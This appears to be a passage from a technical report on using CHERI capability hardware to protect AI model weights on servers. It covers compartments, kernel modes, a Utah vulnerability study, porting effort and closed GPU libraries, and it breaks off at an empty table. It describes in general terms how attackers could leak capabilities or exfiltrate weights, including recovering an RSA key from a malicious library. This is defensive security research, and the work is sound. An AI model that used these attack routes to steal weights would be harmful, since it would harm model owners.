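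For the JPEG decoder, the speed of CHERI compartments may not matter much either. An operator can already run an old decoder in a separate process on an ordinary server. Even 40,000 cycles is only 16 microseconds at 2.5 GHz, while decoding a large photo takes milliseconds. CHERI's advantage is greater for libraries that a program calls thousands of times a second, or for code that cannot easily move to another process. *Compartmentalising eBPF with Morello* (Leaf, 2024) proposed a hybrid compartment for one such case, the small eBPF programs that Linux compiles at run time and runs inside the kernel.

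### How much the developers rebuilt

None of the main tests confined a supplier's binary exactly as it came.

| Design | Confined code | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | zlib and tcpdump's packet parsers | Recompiled everything in the compartments as pure-capability code |
| Sartakov and colleagues | NGINX, Redis, Python and its encryption library | Supplied an adapted C library and library OS; changed the programs to use the new communication calls |
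| Kressel and colleagues | Five libsodium functions; the file system code under SQLite | Annotated the source and rebuilt it with a special memory layout; under 300 lines for SQLite |
| Ferraro and colleagues | DPDK, F-Stack and iperf3 | Changed 152 lines of F-Stack (about 1%), adapted the other two, and linked everything to an adapted C library |

CAP-VMs comes closest to confining a program that was never recompiled, because a program that doesn't need the faster communication can keep its code unchanged. The program still has to use the adapted C library, which redirects its system calls. A binary with its own built-in copy of the C library would presumably fail, since the kernel ignores its direct system calls. Some closed-source libraries might therefore need a new build from their supplier, though a much simpler one than a pure-capability port.

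### What confined code can still leak

Confinement protects the rest of the program from the old code, but it does not protect the old code from its own bugs or protect any data the old code has been given.

The JPEG decoder never needs the weights, so its DDC can exclude them. If an attacker takes over the decoder with a malicious image, they can read 256 MiB of image data and return false pixels. That region might also contain other clients' images. The tcpdump design limits that risk by resetting each compartment after a set time or number of packets, and a server could reset the decoder's compartment after each image.

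An old library that multiplies weights has to read them. Its DDC would have to cover the weights, its working memory and the client's input in one range, perhaps the full 80 GB. An over-read within that range could still copy weights into a result, as in the unconfined legacy server.

Confinement would still limit an attacker who took over such a library. The attacker could not open a network connection and would have to hide the weights in the results the library returns. If each reply carried 4 KB of stolen weights, the whole model would take about 20 million replies. The server could slow this further by limiting the size of results. It could also expose one layer of the model at a time, but a DDC covers only one contiguous range, so the server might have to copy each layer next to the library's working memory. That would be slow for layers of a gigabyte or more.

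The trusted server also has to check what the decoder returns. If a hijacked decoder reports an image larger than the one it produced, and the server copies that many bytes out of the region, the server repeats the Heartbleed mistake. A legacy server might then leak weights, while a pure-capability server would get an exception. Running the old decoder is therefore safest when the server that calls it has been converted to pure-capability code.

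Confinement leaves a further gap if the attacker can run code in the same address space as the weights. In Spectre-type attacks, a program manipulates the processor's prediction hardware so that it accesses secret data, then infers the data from timing. Grisenthwaite and colleagues say that the Morello prototype does not address these attacks, and Sartakov and colleagues exclude side channels from their analysis. Moving the decoder to another machine would be safer in this respect than confining it beside the weights.

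### Library compartments

CheriBSD has a more automatic kind of compartment. Its run-time linker, which loads shared libraries and connects them to the program, can put each library in its own compartment. According to CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization*, the linker gives a library capabilities only for the variables and functions it declares it needs, and inserts a short piece of switching code wherever a call crosses a compartment boundary.

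CheriBSD (2025) reports that by 2025 the developers could generally run the whole system this way, including a full desktop. But according to CheriBSD's *compartmentalization, c18n*, the feature works only for dynamically linked pure-capability programs, so it cannot confine the old JPEG decoder. It still shows how well software can maintain a boundary when the hardware works correctly.

Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Morello boards in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*. They assumed that an attacker already runs code in an unprivileged library, for example because someone tampered with the library before the operator installed it. The attacker wants data that belongs to the main program or another library, and can call common functions, including the memory allocator and the function that loads further libraries.

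They excluded attacks through direct system calls and through special files such as the one Linux provides for reading a process's memory. A real attacker would try both, so an operator would have to block them separately, as CAP-VMs does for system calls.

### Why capabilities leaked

The researchers found two broad classes of leak. The first comes from the dynamic linker. When a program loads a library, the linker returns a handle for later requests, which is a pointer to the linker's private records. On an ordinary machine, C programmers treat the handle as opaque by convention. On CHERI, the handle is a valid capability, and the records contain capabilities to every loaded library and the main program, so the caller gets far more access than it requested.

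The other class comes from capabilities left behind in memory. Functions leave old data on the stack, and allocators leave it in reused heap blocks. Capabilities in that data may keep their tags, and whoever can read the memory can use them. Each recovered capability may lead to memory that holds more, so a small leak can expose much of the process's memory. Watson and colleagues named leaked capabilities as a key concern in 2015.

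Guzairov and colleagues tried four attacks, one on the linker, one on the stack and two on the heap.

| Source of the leak | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with library compartments and revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Linker's private records | Worked | Worked |
| Capabilities left on the stack | Worked | Stopped by separate stacks for each compartment |
| Capabilities left in reused heap memory | Worked | Worked |
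| Pointers kept to freed heap memory | Worked | Stopped by revocation |

In a final demonstration on CheriBSD, with compartments active, the malicious library recovered an RSA private key that the main program had generated with OpenSSL and never shared. The key was easier to find because the researchers had used a debugger to learn roughly where it was, and because the program stored it as text with a recognisable header. Weights might be easier to find than the key, because a capability records the length of the memory it covers and few other objects in a server are 80 GB long.

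The proposed repairs are all in software:

- The linker could seal its handles, so that only the linker can look inside them.
- The allocator could erase memory before reusing it, at some cost in speed.
- Trusted and untrusted compartments could use different allocators.
- The program could keep its secret data sealed and unseal it only while using it.

Sealing works only if the attacker cannot get the sealing key. A sample program for Morello Linux left the sealing key on the stack, and the researchers used it to unseal the secret.

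### Are these failures of CHERI?

Guzairov and colleagues say that the architecture is not at fault, and they are right in that the hardware followed its rules. No attack forged a capability or exceeded its bounds. The linker and the allocator gave out valid capabilities that they should have kept or erased. A software update can fix this without a new chip, and CheriBSD's separate stacks show that such fixes can work.

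CheriBSD's developers had not promised to stop this attacker either. Its manual says that the feature is experimental and doesn't yet isolate compartments completely. The known problems it lists include the library-loading function and the ability of any compartment to read another's thread-local variables. The developers' stated aim is to contain a library that was benign when installed but was later hijacked by malicious data. Such a library might not be linked to the loading function, whereas one written to be malicious can declare any links.

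Even with this defence, an attacker who can run arbitrary code in a hijacked library can search that library's heap memory, just as a malicious library could. The linker and the processor are also both part of the trusted computing base, and which one was at fault makes little difference to an operator whose weights have leaked. The hardware prevents code from creating access it was never given, but the linker, allocator and switching code must still give out only the right access.

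Old programs under a narrow DDC might avoid some of these leaks, because they need few capabilities. In CAP-VMs, a compartment receives three sealed capabilities plus any it needs for communication, and it cannot store capabilities in memory, so there should be few for an attacker to find. Each compartment also has its own C library and heap instead of sharing the server's. But Guzairov and colleagues did not test CAP-VMs, and its safety depends on the Intravisor correctly handling 39 kinds of request from confined code.

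## How much depends on whether the kernel is pure-capability?

Every compartment described so far depends on the kernel. The kernel controls the page tables, starts each program and creates the program's first capabilities. An attacker who takes over the kernel can therefore get around any protection inside a program.

CheriBSD has two kernel builds, hybrid and pure-capability. The hybrid kernel lets programs use capabilities but makes little use of them in its own code, according to CheriBSD's *Kernel compilation modes*. The pure-capability kernel also protects its internal components, such as the network stack, against memory errors. Both kernels can run hybrid and pure-capability processes, according to CheriBSD's *Userlevel process environments*. The term "hybrid process" there includes old programs that haven't been recompiled.

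### The four combinations

Suppose the example model server, which has 80 GB of weights, shares its host with a monitoring program that never needs the weights. A remote client might exploit an over-read in the server. A different attacker might take over the monitoring program and then attack the kernel through system calls. The table shows the worst case for each combination.

| Kernel | Model server | Over-read in the server | Memory error in the kernel |
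|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Hybrid | Reaches the weights | Reaches the weights |
| Hybrid | Pure-capability | Exception | Reaches the weights |
| Pure-capability | Hybrid | Reaches the weights | Exception if the access is out of bounds; can reach the weights if the kernel uses freed memory |
| Pure-capability | Pure-capability | Exception | Exception if the access is out of bounds; can reach the weights if the kernel uses freed memory |

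A pure-capability server on a hybrid kernel stops the remote client's over-read, but its weights are exposed to anyone who can exploit the kernel. That could include a remote attacker if the kernel's network code has an exploitable bug.

A pure-capability kernel makes it harder to reach the weights from the monitoring program, but it can do little about bugs in a hybrid server. Davis explains that when the server passes an integer pointer in a system call, the kernel usually limits the resulting capability to the length the server supplies, even if that length is wrong. For text strings, which arrive without a length, the capability covers everything in the server's DDC.

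A kernel bug can expose every process on the host, whereas a bug in the server exposes only that server's memory. But remote clients can usually reach the server's code more easily than most of the kernel's, so an operator would want to convert both to pure-capability code.

### How the kernel reaches a program's memory

FreeBSD's kernel has a "direct map", a region of virtual memory through which it can reach all physical memory. If the direct map starts at virtual address *D* and a page of weights is at physical address *P*, the kernel can read that page at address *D* + *P*. The server reads the same page through its own capability, but the bounds on that capability don't affect the kernel's load.

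In a hybrid kernel, an integer pointer is enough to read the weights, because the kernel's DDC has to cover the memory that its integer pointers use. An attacker who controls such a pointer and can see what the kernel reads through it could copy the weights page by page.

An attacker who can run code in the kernel has even more options. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* that the CheriBSD kernel keeps root capabilities covering the entire kernel and user address spaces. The attacker could derive a capability to the weights from these and pass it to the monitoring program. They could also change the page tables so that a capability the monitoring program already holds gives access to the weights. Neither attack breaks the provenance or monotonicity rule.

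A pure-capability kernel can stop some attackers before they get that far. In March 2026, FreeBSD (2026) fixed a bug that let a remote attacker run code in the kernel. The bug was in RPCSEC_GSS, a kernel module that FreeBSD's network file server uses to authenticate clients. Davis (2026) reports in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that a Cambridge researcher reproduced the first step of the attack, a stack buffer overflow, on CheriBSD. The processor raised an exception before the overflow corrupted any memory.

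The exception still forces the kernel to reboot, so the attacker can cause an outage but cannot take control. A hybrid kernel would probably have missed the overflow, because the pointer would have been an integer. The bug could matter to an AI company that stored weight files on a FreeBSD server using this module.

### The Utah study of 439 vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues, at the University of Utah, estimated how many real kernel vulnerabilities CHERI would block. They began with 101 FreeBSD vulnerabilities from an 11-year period. Because that sample was small, they added 100 randomly chosen Linux vulnerabilities from 2025, plus 234 Linux device driver vulnerabilities that an earlier study of the Rust programming language had used. These groups add up to 435, but the study's tables total 439.

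At least two people examined each vulnerability and recorded its cause, such as a missing check on input, and its manifestation, such as a read outside an object. The manifestation largely determines whether CHERI helps, because the processor can detect a bad memory access but not the mistake that led to it. The results are therefore judgements about each bug, not counts of attacks that failed on a CHERI machine.

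| Manifestation | Cases | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Invalid pointer, most often null | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Use after free | 113 | 0 | 113 |
| Access-control violation | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Other violation of intended behaviour | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory or other resource never released | 24 | 0 | 0 |
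| Processor never released | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Object freed twice | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Explicit exception or panic | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Control-flow violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **439** | **154 (35%)** | **267 (61%)** |

No CheriBSD kernel had revocation at the time of the study, so the 35% figure applies to the existing system and the 61% figure to a hypothetical one. Revocation makes the most difference for race conditions, in which two threads use the same object at once. CHERI would block 55 of the 68 race conditions with revocation, but only 8 without it.

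Driver bugs make up 234 of the 439 cases in the sample, and CHERI does better on those. For the other 205, the figures are 32% without revocation and 49% with it.

The percentages also include many bugs that would not help anyone steal weights. A null pointer usually crashes an ordinary kernel anyway, so CHERI's exception changes little. A rough recount that excludes invalid pointers, explicit panics and the two kinds of failure to release something leaves 317 cases. CHERI would block 94 of these (30%) without revocation and 207 (65%) with it. Revocation therefore matters even more for preventing theft than it does in the full count.

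### What stays open

Uninitialised memory is probably the most direct risk to weights among the bugs that CHERI leaves open. For speed, the Linux and FreeBSD allocators don't normally erase memory before reusing it. Like the example server that reused a freed block for a reply, the kernel can therefore leak leftover weights, possibly to a different program.

CheriBSD limits what else such a leak can reveal. Davis explains that the kernel's usual functions for copying data to and from programs now drop tags, so developers must call a different function to pass a pointer. More than 90% of the places where CheriBSD copies such data do not need to pass pointers. If a leaked buffer contains a kernel capability, the program therefore normally receives only a number that it cannot use as a pointer.

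Missing permission checks also remain exploitable. Li and colleagues describe one in the Linux driver for Ceph, a distributed storage system. A process that ran as root but had given up all its special privileges could still attach and remove Ceph storage devices. On a host that kept weights in Ceph, an attacker might have used this flaw to attach the volume that held them.

The one control-flow case in the sample was in a FreeBSD driver for virtual network interfaces. The driver treated a user-supplied argument as a pointer to one of its own structures, which contained pointers to functions. The researchers judged that CHERI would not stop an attacker from supplying a fake structure.

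### Drivers in C with CHERI, or in Rust

Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, so kernel developers could rewrite drivers in Rust instead of recompiling them for CHERI. Li and colleagues estimate that CHERI would block 38% of the 234 driver vulnerabilities without revocation and 70% with it, and that Rust would block 84%.

| Manifestation | Driver cases | CHERI with revocation | Rust |
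|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object | 49 | 49 | 45 |
| Use after free | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Invalid pointer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Object freed twice | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Resource never released | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| All other kinds | 30 | 0 | 7 |

With revocation, CHERI would stop slightly more of the bad memory accesses than Rust. For example, one USB driver kept using stored data about a device after someone had removed the device. CHERI would invalidate the old pointer, but the researchers thought a Rust version could repeat the mistake, because the design was wrong and the driver could contain code marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less. Rust's advantage is mostly in double frees and unreleased resources, which its ownership rules prevent. Unreleased resources mainly let an attacker exhaust the machine's memory, so they matter less for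 protecting weights.

Without revocation, CHERI stops none of the 77 use-after-free bugs, so Rust's lead is much larger. An operator choosing between the two for a real host today would have to use that comparison.

Adapting a kernel to CHERI requires much less new code than rewriting it in Rust. Adding pure-capability mode to the FreeBSD kernel took about seven months, after years of work on pure-capability programs. By March 2025 the related changes came to 16,850 lines, and a typical driver needed only a few. Drivers make up about 70% of the code in a kernel such as Linux, so rewriting them all in Rust would be an enormous job.

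Rust and CHERI can also work together. Edge reports that Shaw expects a Rust compiler for CHERI. On a CHERI machine, capability bounds would limit the damage from a mistake in unsafe Rust code.

### Why revocation is hard inside a kernel

For user programs, the kernel sweeps one process at a time. Kurd describes a short first phase in which all of the process's threads stop while the kernel searches their registers. The threads then resume while the kernel finishes the sweep.

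All programs share the kernel's memory, so the first phase of sweeping it would have to stop every thread on the machine. The kernel also allocates and frees objects very often. Linux, for example, allocates memory for every network packet. Li and colleagues expect the frequent scans, and the page faults from checking capabilities as they are loaded, to add a lot of overhead. They say it is not yet clear whether a practical scheme is possible.

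A host with a 400 Gbit/s network link can receive 50 GB of packets a second. If the kernel put every packet's memory in quarantine after use, it would fill a 1 GB quarantine in 20 milliseconds and need about 50 sweeps a second. Fast network drivers often avoid the allocator by recycling their own buffers. That would reduce the number of sweeps, but revocation would not protect those buffers.

Kernels also build allocators on top of other allocators. *PoisonCap* notes that CHERI's current method normally records freed memory for only one layer, and that covering several layers would probably require a separate record for each. The PoisonCap design lets each layer mark the memory it has freed, which might suit a kernel, but the prototype protects user programs.

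Even with kernel revocation, some old pointers would still work. Li and colleagues note that it does not cover stack objects or a driver's global variables. In one Linux vulnerability, delayed work in the kernel used a video driver's data after the kernel had unloaded the driver.

No kernel appears to have gained revocation since the study. CheriBSD's website still lists only spatial safety for the kernel. In slides from June 2026, Davis classed temporal safety as only a "hypothetical" fix for recent FreeBSD vulnerabilities. Codasip is porting revocation to CHERI Linux, but the version Kurd describes is for user programs. According to the CHERI Alliance's Linux roadmap, CheriBSD's developers plan to work on temporal safety for the kernel heap.

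### Kernel capabilities that cover all of memory

A pure-capability kernel still needs some very wide capabilities. The Utah researchers' main example is `PHYS_TO_DMAP`, FreeBSD code that converts a physical address into a pointer in the direct map. Drivers commonly use it to reach a device's registers. The driver cannot specify how many bytes it needs, so in CheriBSD the resulting capability covers the whole direct map.

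Suppose a driver needs a 64-byte block of registers and gets its pointer this way. If an attacker can make the driver use a wrong offset, the driver may read any physical memory, including the weights. An allocator that returns a capability to its entire pool has the same problem, but here the pool is the whole machine's memory.

CheriBSD's developers added a narrower version, `PHYS_TO_DMAP_PAGE`, whose capability covers only one page. On a 4 KiB page, a wrong offset could reveal at most 2,048 weights of 16 bits each. Li and colleagues counted 401 uses of the original code, of which the developers had converted 107. An attacker would also need a bug that lets them influence the pointer, so the other 294 are not necessarily vulnerable, but one mistake in any of them could have very large effects.

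FreeBSD's hypervisor, bhyve, has its own root capabilities with wide access. The kernel also deliberately loosens some bounds so that code with a pointer to one field can reach the structure containing it. Elsewhere, the kernel calculates a capability's bounds from a length, so an attacker who can influence that length may obtain bounds that are too wide.

The kernel normally reads a pure-capability program's buffer through the program's own capability. Davis describes an exception for certain fast operations, where the kernel checks the capability once and then accesses the pages directly. If the code that follows calculates the wrong length, the capability's bounds will not stop the resulting access.

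### Where the kernels stand

CheriBSD's developers made the pure-capability kernel the default on Morello in release 24.05, though they warned at the time that its performance was less well studied than the hybrid kernel's. They have kept the hybrid kernel for comparison. The CHERI Alliance's roadmap suggests that they may eventually drop it, because annotating pointers by hand and translating between the two kinds of program take a lot of work.

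Developers are also moving CHERI support into FreeBSD itself, starting with the kernel. By June 2026, Davis's team had a pure-capability FreeBSD kernel running unmodified FreeBSD programs on Morello and RISC-V, which is the mixed deployment in the third row of the first table. Most tests of pure-capability programs also passed. The team aims to include CHERI in FreeBSD 16.0, due in December 2027 according to the CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD*. The planned temporal safety covers only user programs.

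Linux is further behind. Morello Linux uses a hybrid kernel. Codasip's team started from that code and then wrote a cleaner pure-capability version for RISC-V. *Porting Linux to CHERI* (Shaw, April 2025) reported that the team had changed 4,133 files and had fully or partly disabled several major features, including loadable modules, virtual machines and ACPI, the interface that server firmware uses to describe the hardware. Most GPU servers rely on loadable modules and ACPI.

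In August 2025 the team got Linux 6.16 running in pure-capability mode. Edge reports that networking and PCIe, the bus that connects most GPUs, were working, but that the kernel did not yet pass all of a standard set of tests. The Capable Hub's *Linux*, a page in a catalogue of CHERI software, lists a January 2026 version based on Linux 6.18. None of these reports describes a GPU running under the new kernel.

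### Can a driver have its own compartment?

In an ordinary kernel, a bug in any driver can expose everything. If each driver ran in its own compartment, an attacker who took over a USB driver would still have no capability to the weights. Compartments might also prevent some crashes. Davis suggests that, with suitable compartments, the overflow in RPCSEC_GSS might have stopped only that module instead of the whole kernel.

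Shaw said at the Linux Security Summit Europe in August 2025 that Codasip's team planned to try this with Linux kernel modules. He cited an analysis of kernel bugs from 2022, in which memory safety or compartments could have mitigated 87% of the high-severity vulnerabilities. That figure is higher than the Utah study's 61% partly because it also counts compartments, and it covers only severe bugs.

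Elena Reshetova, one of the summit's organisers, doubted that the plan made sense for Linux, because the kernel was not designed for compartments and adding them would be a fundamental change. Shaw agreed that it would be "very challenging", and had already said that modules need a lot of access to the main kernel. But he thought it was possible "at least to some extent", and pointed to an earlier research project that used other hardware features to divide the kernel.

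Existing prototypes partly support both. According to the CHERI Alliance, a version of Linux for processors without a memory management unit can already confine simple modules such as device drivers, and CheriBSD has an early prototype on Morello. The roadmap still describes kernel compartments as research that may not be a short-term goal for CHERI Linux. The Capable Hub reports that CheriBSD's developers are working on them with funding from DARPA, the US military research agency.

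How much this would protect weights depends on which memory each driver needs to access. A USB driver doesn't need the weights, but a driver that moves them between memory and a device may need access to all 80 GB. The compartment would also fail if the kernel gave the driver even one capability to the whole direct map, so developers would first have to narrow many of the remaining 294 uses.

A driver can also be confined without a CHERI processor. *Kage* (Yedidia, October 2026) presents an experimental system that compiles Linux drivers so that they can reach only part of the kernel's memory. Because the compiler adds the restrictions, an operator could try Kage on an existing GPU server, but only for drivers that someone can recompile.

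## Which parts of a machine learning host would stay legacy?

An operator could probably recompile the GPU driver. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the libraries above the driver are the most likely to stay legacy, because NVIDIA supplies them only as binaries. A model server loads those libraries into the same process as Python and the machine learning framework, so they could keep the whole process legacy even though most of its other code is open source.

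The table covers the host from the firmware up. Nobody appears to have published a plan for converting such a server, so the last column is inferred, on the assumption that the operator can recompile any software with published source but cannot get suppliers to change their products.

| Component | Source available? | Handles plaintext weights? | What makes porting hard | Likely mode (inference) |
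|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Usually not | Not normally, but it could read all of memory | The board's supplier has to rebuild it | Hybrid |
| Management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration | Usually not | Not normally | It has its own processor | Legacy |
| Hypervisor | Yes for KVM and Xen | It can read its guests' memory | It controls page tables and virtual devices | Hybrid |
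| Linux kernel | Yes | Yes, in file caches and buffers | Much of its code stores pointers as plain integers | Hybrid at first, pure-capability later |
| GPU kernel driver | Yes for NVIDIA's current GPUs | It sets up transfers to the GPU | It must match the closed libraries in every release | Hybrid |
| GPU vendor's runtime and maths libraries | No for NVIDIA | Yes, when copying them to the GPU | Only the vendor can recompile them | Legacy |
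| Communication libraries, such as NCCL, which exchange data between GPUs | Yes for NCCL | Yes, when weights move between GPUs | They depend on the closed runtime | Legacy |
| Python interpreter | Yes | It holds references to them | Low-level pointer handling; calls into compiled libraries | Legacy in the GPU process, pure-capability elsewhere |
| PyTorch, a machine learning framework, or a serving engine, which schedules client requests | Yes for PyTorch and several engines | Yes | Custom allocators; the closed runtime | Legacy |
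| Run-time compilers | Partly | Not normally | They generate machine code themselves | Legacy |
| Storage and network services | Mostly | Yes, if they decrypt or send weights | Fairly little | Pure-capability |

Boot firmware probably needs at least some capability code, because it has to pass capabilities to the boot loader. A new host CPU would not affect the management controller.

### What NVIDIA publishes

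NVIDIA's Linux driver has a kernel part and a user-space part. NVIDIA first released source code for the kernel modules in May 2022. According to its current driver documentation, the installer chooses the open modules by default, and GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards work only with them. But NVIDIA supplies the same user-space components with both the open and the proprietary modules, so releasing the kernel source did not make CUDA, its platform for general computation on GPUs, open source.

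A reply on NVIDIA's behalf in the developer forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* describes the user-space components as proprietary and recommends using them with the open kernel modules. *Open Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the news site LWN, lists `libcuda`, `libcudart` and `libnvidia-ml` among the closed libraries.

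An operator could recompile the open kernel modules for a CHERI kernel, but would have to repeat the work for every update. NVIDIA requires all parts of the driver to come from the same release, so an old ported module would not work with new CUDA libraries.

The closed libraries' requests to the kernel module can contain 64-bit pointers. For a pure-capability module, someone would also have to write a conversion for each such request, much as CheriBSD's developers did for system calls.

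Some of the driver's code no longer runs on the host. According to cypherpunks2, NVIDIA moved low-level GPU management into binary firmware that runs on a small processor inside the GPU. File sizes on threedots.ovh, a personal website, are consistent with this. The main driver binary is 44 MB in the proprietary version and 6.3 MB in the open one, though part of the difference is firmware in the proprietary file. A CHERI host CPU cannot check memory accesses by code running on the GPU.

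AMD publishes most of the source code for ROCm, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, so an operator with AMD GPUs might be able to convert more of the host than one with Nvidia GPUs.

### Why one closed library affects the whole process

When a Python program uses a GPU, it loads PyTorch, which loads the CUDA libraries. They all share an address space and exchange data structures that contain pointers. Pure-capability and legacy code cannot exchange such structures directly.

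Leaving the whole process legacy would be easiest, but it would expose the weights to bugs even in open code that the operator could have converted.

The operator could instead confine the CUDA libraries with a narrow DDC, as described earlier for a JPEG decoder. That would take much more work than confining the decoder, because the CUDA interface has many functions and the confined region would have to include the buffers from which the libraries copy weights.

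A third option is to split the server into two processes. A pure-capability front end would handle client connections and turn requests into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model takes as input. A legacy worker would hold the weights and the GPU libraries. A request is usually a few kilobytes of tokens, so passing it between processes would add negligible overhead. An over-read in the front end could not reach the weights, but ordinary process separation would achieve that without CHERI. CHERI would make the front end harder to take over, so fewer attackers could send the worker malicious input.

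CheriBSD's desktop is a working example of such a compromise. According to CheriBSD's *CheriABI desktop environment (experimental)*, the installer provides a pure-capability KDE desktop with a hybrid build of the Chromium browser.

### How many lines a port changes

KDE is the usual evidence that porting software to CHERI is easy. In the original study, *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021), Watson, Laurie and Richardson changed 0.026% of about 6 million lines of code in three staff-months. They also reviewed past vulnerabilities and judged that CHERI would probably have mitigated 43% of those in KDE and all of those in the supporting libraries, most of which process images. An image decoder with available source code would therefore be a good early candidate for porting.

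The KDE study used an emulator and did only limited testing of the running software. It also left out the JavaScript engine in the desktop's web component, because language runtimes are harder to port. Some runtimes generate machine code, and some compress pointers to save memory. A machine learning host depends heavily on such software, so the KDE figure is probably too optimistic for the host's central parts.

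In *Memory safety with CHERI capabilities*, Gutstein (2022) ported JavaScriptCore, Safari's JavaScript engine, and compared the changes with those in earlier ports. Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa (2026) ported CRuby, the standard Ruby interpreter.

| Software | Lines changed | Share of code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | 0 | 0% |
| KDE desktop and its libraries | About 1,600 | 0.026% |
| CRuby, interpreter only | 464 | 0.077% |
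| PostgreSQL database | 803 | 0.11% |
| NGINX web server | 145 | 0.11% |
| JavaScriptCore, portable interpreter | 547 | 0.12% |
| JavaScriptCore, faster interpreter | 2,641 | 0.59% |
| JavaScriptCore, with its simplest run-time compiler | 4,176 | 0.94% |
| FreeBSD kernel, early port | 34,105 | 1.40% |

The small share of lines changed in OpenSSH, PostgreSQL and NGINX is the main reason to expect that storage and network services could become pure-capability first. At PostgreSQL's rate, a machine learning framework with 2 million lines of C and C++ would need about 2,200 changed lines. That is manageable if closed libraries don't block the port.

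### What goes wrong in an interpreter

CRuby stores every Ruby value in one integer type, which may hold a number or a pointer. Liu and colleagues changed that type to `uintptr_t`, so each value grew from 64 to 128 bits. They also changed code that relied on assumptions that hold on ordinary processors but fail on CHERI.

CRuby's garbage collector searches the stack for pointers to objects that are still in use. It takes the address of a local variable as the top of the stack and reads onward from there. On CHERI, the pointer to that variable allows access only to that variable, so the second read causes an exception. The researchers started the search from the stack pointer's capability instead.

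The collector also treated any number that looked like an address as a pointer, and CHERI raised an exception when the collector tried to use it. Checking the tag first fixed the problem and made the collector more accurate. Gutstein found the same problem in JavaScriptCore and fixed it with two lines of code.

Some errors raised no exception. One function counted characters by reading text in blocks the size of a `uintptr_t`. On CHERI that type takes up 128 bits, but only 64 of them hold ordinary data, so the function skipped half the text and returned a wrong count. A similar mistake in numerical code could change a model's output, and an operator might take longer to notice that than a crash.

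The CRuby port passes 29,609 of 34,046 tests, or 87%. One crashing test program accounts for 2,931 of the failures and a missing library for another 818, which leaves 688 unexplained. The port omits the run-time compilers and the interface for calling functions in other languages. A Python port without that interface would be of little use on a GPU server.

The port also sets bounds around whole pages of Ruby objects instead of single objects, so an overflow from one object into its neighbour on the same page would go unnoticed. JavaScriptCore's allocator at first had the same weakness, with bounds covering 16 KB. Gutstein found that narrowing them would take only one added line in each of three places.

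Small Python interpreters already run on CHERI. Developers have ported MicroPython, which is for embedded devices, but it cannot run PyTorch.

### Compilers that run inside the program

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates code into machine instructions while the program runs. JavaScriptCore's JIT compiler used to write function addresses into the generated instructions as numbers. That does not work on CHERI, so Gutstein made the compiler store a capability next to the instructions and load it from there. This required turning off one optimisation, because capabilities need stricter alignment than instructions.

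The finished port gave the same results as the ordinary version on a standard set of JavaScript conformance tests. It did not include JavaScriptCore's two optimising compilers, which produce the fastest code.

Machine learning frameworks have JIT compilers too, but many of them produce instructions for the GPU. Those instructions contain no capabilities, so developers would not have to add capability support to the code generator. They would need to convert only the compiler's own data structures, which should be closer to an ordinary port. On NVIDIA hardware, however, the last stage of compilation is closed source. Compilers that target the host CPU would need the same kind of work as JavaScriptCore's. Edge reports that the compiler for Linux's eBPF programs also lacks capability support. That could affect network and monitoring tools on the host.

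### Fifteen teams and a year of porting

Counts of changed lines leave out the time spent finding them. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) analysed reports from 15 industry and university teams that spent up to 12 months porting defence-related software to Morello. One team changed or added only 49 lines to build a library of 216,650 lines, but Faily notes that teams sometimes needed a long time to identify the affected code.

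Missing dependencies were one of six kinds of obstacle. One team could not install a Python package because it needed NumPy and SciPy, which nobody had ported to CheriBSD. Much machine learning software in Python uses NumPy. Some numerical software also contains Fortran, and *Sweet or Sour CHERI* reports that no Fortran programs could be built for Morello (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025).

Another team had trouble with CMake, a common build tool that PyTorch also uses. CMake used pointer size to determine whether the processor was 32-bit or 64-bit, and the 128-bit pointers matched neither.

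The other obstacles were scarce knowledge, missing tools, an unstable platform, poor performance and old assumptions in the code. Documentation was sometimes out of date or scattered across several websites. When a program crashed inside a compartment, one team's debugger could not show the responsible line of source code. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) also found that developers struggled with CHERI's warnings and errors when porting software.

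Faily lists five ways in which a CHERI port could introduce new weaknesses:

- State can leak between compartments, particularly through shared C++ objects.
- Programs can fail to release the memory that compartments use.
- A capability can remain valid after the program has freed its object.
- The compiler's default settings give up some protection to keep old code working.
- Faults in the tools can push developers into insecure workarounds.

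CheriBSD's revocation now covers much of the third risk for user programs. The fourth risk is harder for an operator to notice because the program still compiles and runs. For example, one default lets a pointer to one field of a structure reach the whole structure.

The teams mostly tested whether their software still worked and did little security testing. The study relies on the teams' own reports and one analyst's reading of them, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

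### llama.cpp on Morello

Some teams in the defence study saw slower machine learning inference, but Faily gives no figure and could not tell whether CHERI or the Morello prototype was responsible. Sun and colleagues measured 20 programs on Morello, including llama.cpp, an open-source program that can run language models on an ordinary CPU. The llama.cpp test used a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, with a 512-token prompt and 128 generated tokens.

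They compared hybrid and pure-capability builds with a third, "benchmark" build. The hybrid build was essentially ordinary Arm code. The benchmark build used capabilities for data, but had a single program counter capability (PCC) for the whole program and made function calls with plain integer jumps. This removed some protection, but let them measure how much of the slowdown comes from a weakness in Morello's branch predictor, which guesses which instructions come next.

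| Program | Hybrid | Benchmark | Pure-capability | Change from hybrid to pure-capability | Loads that fetch a capability (pure-capability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
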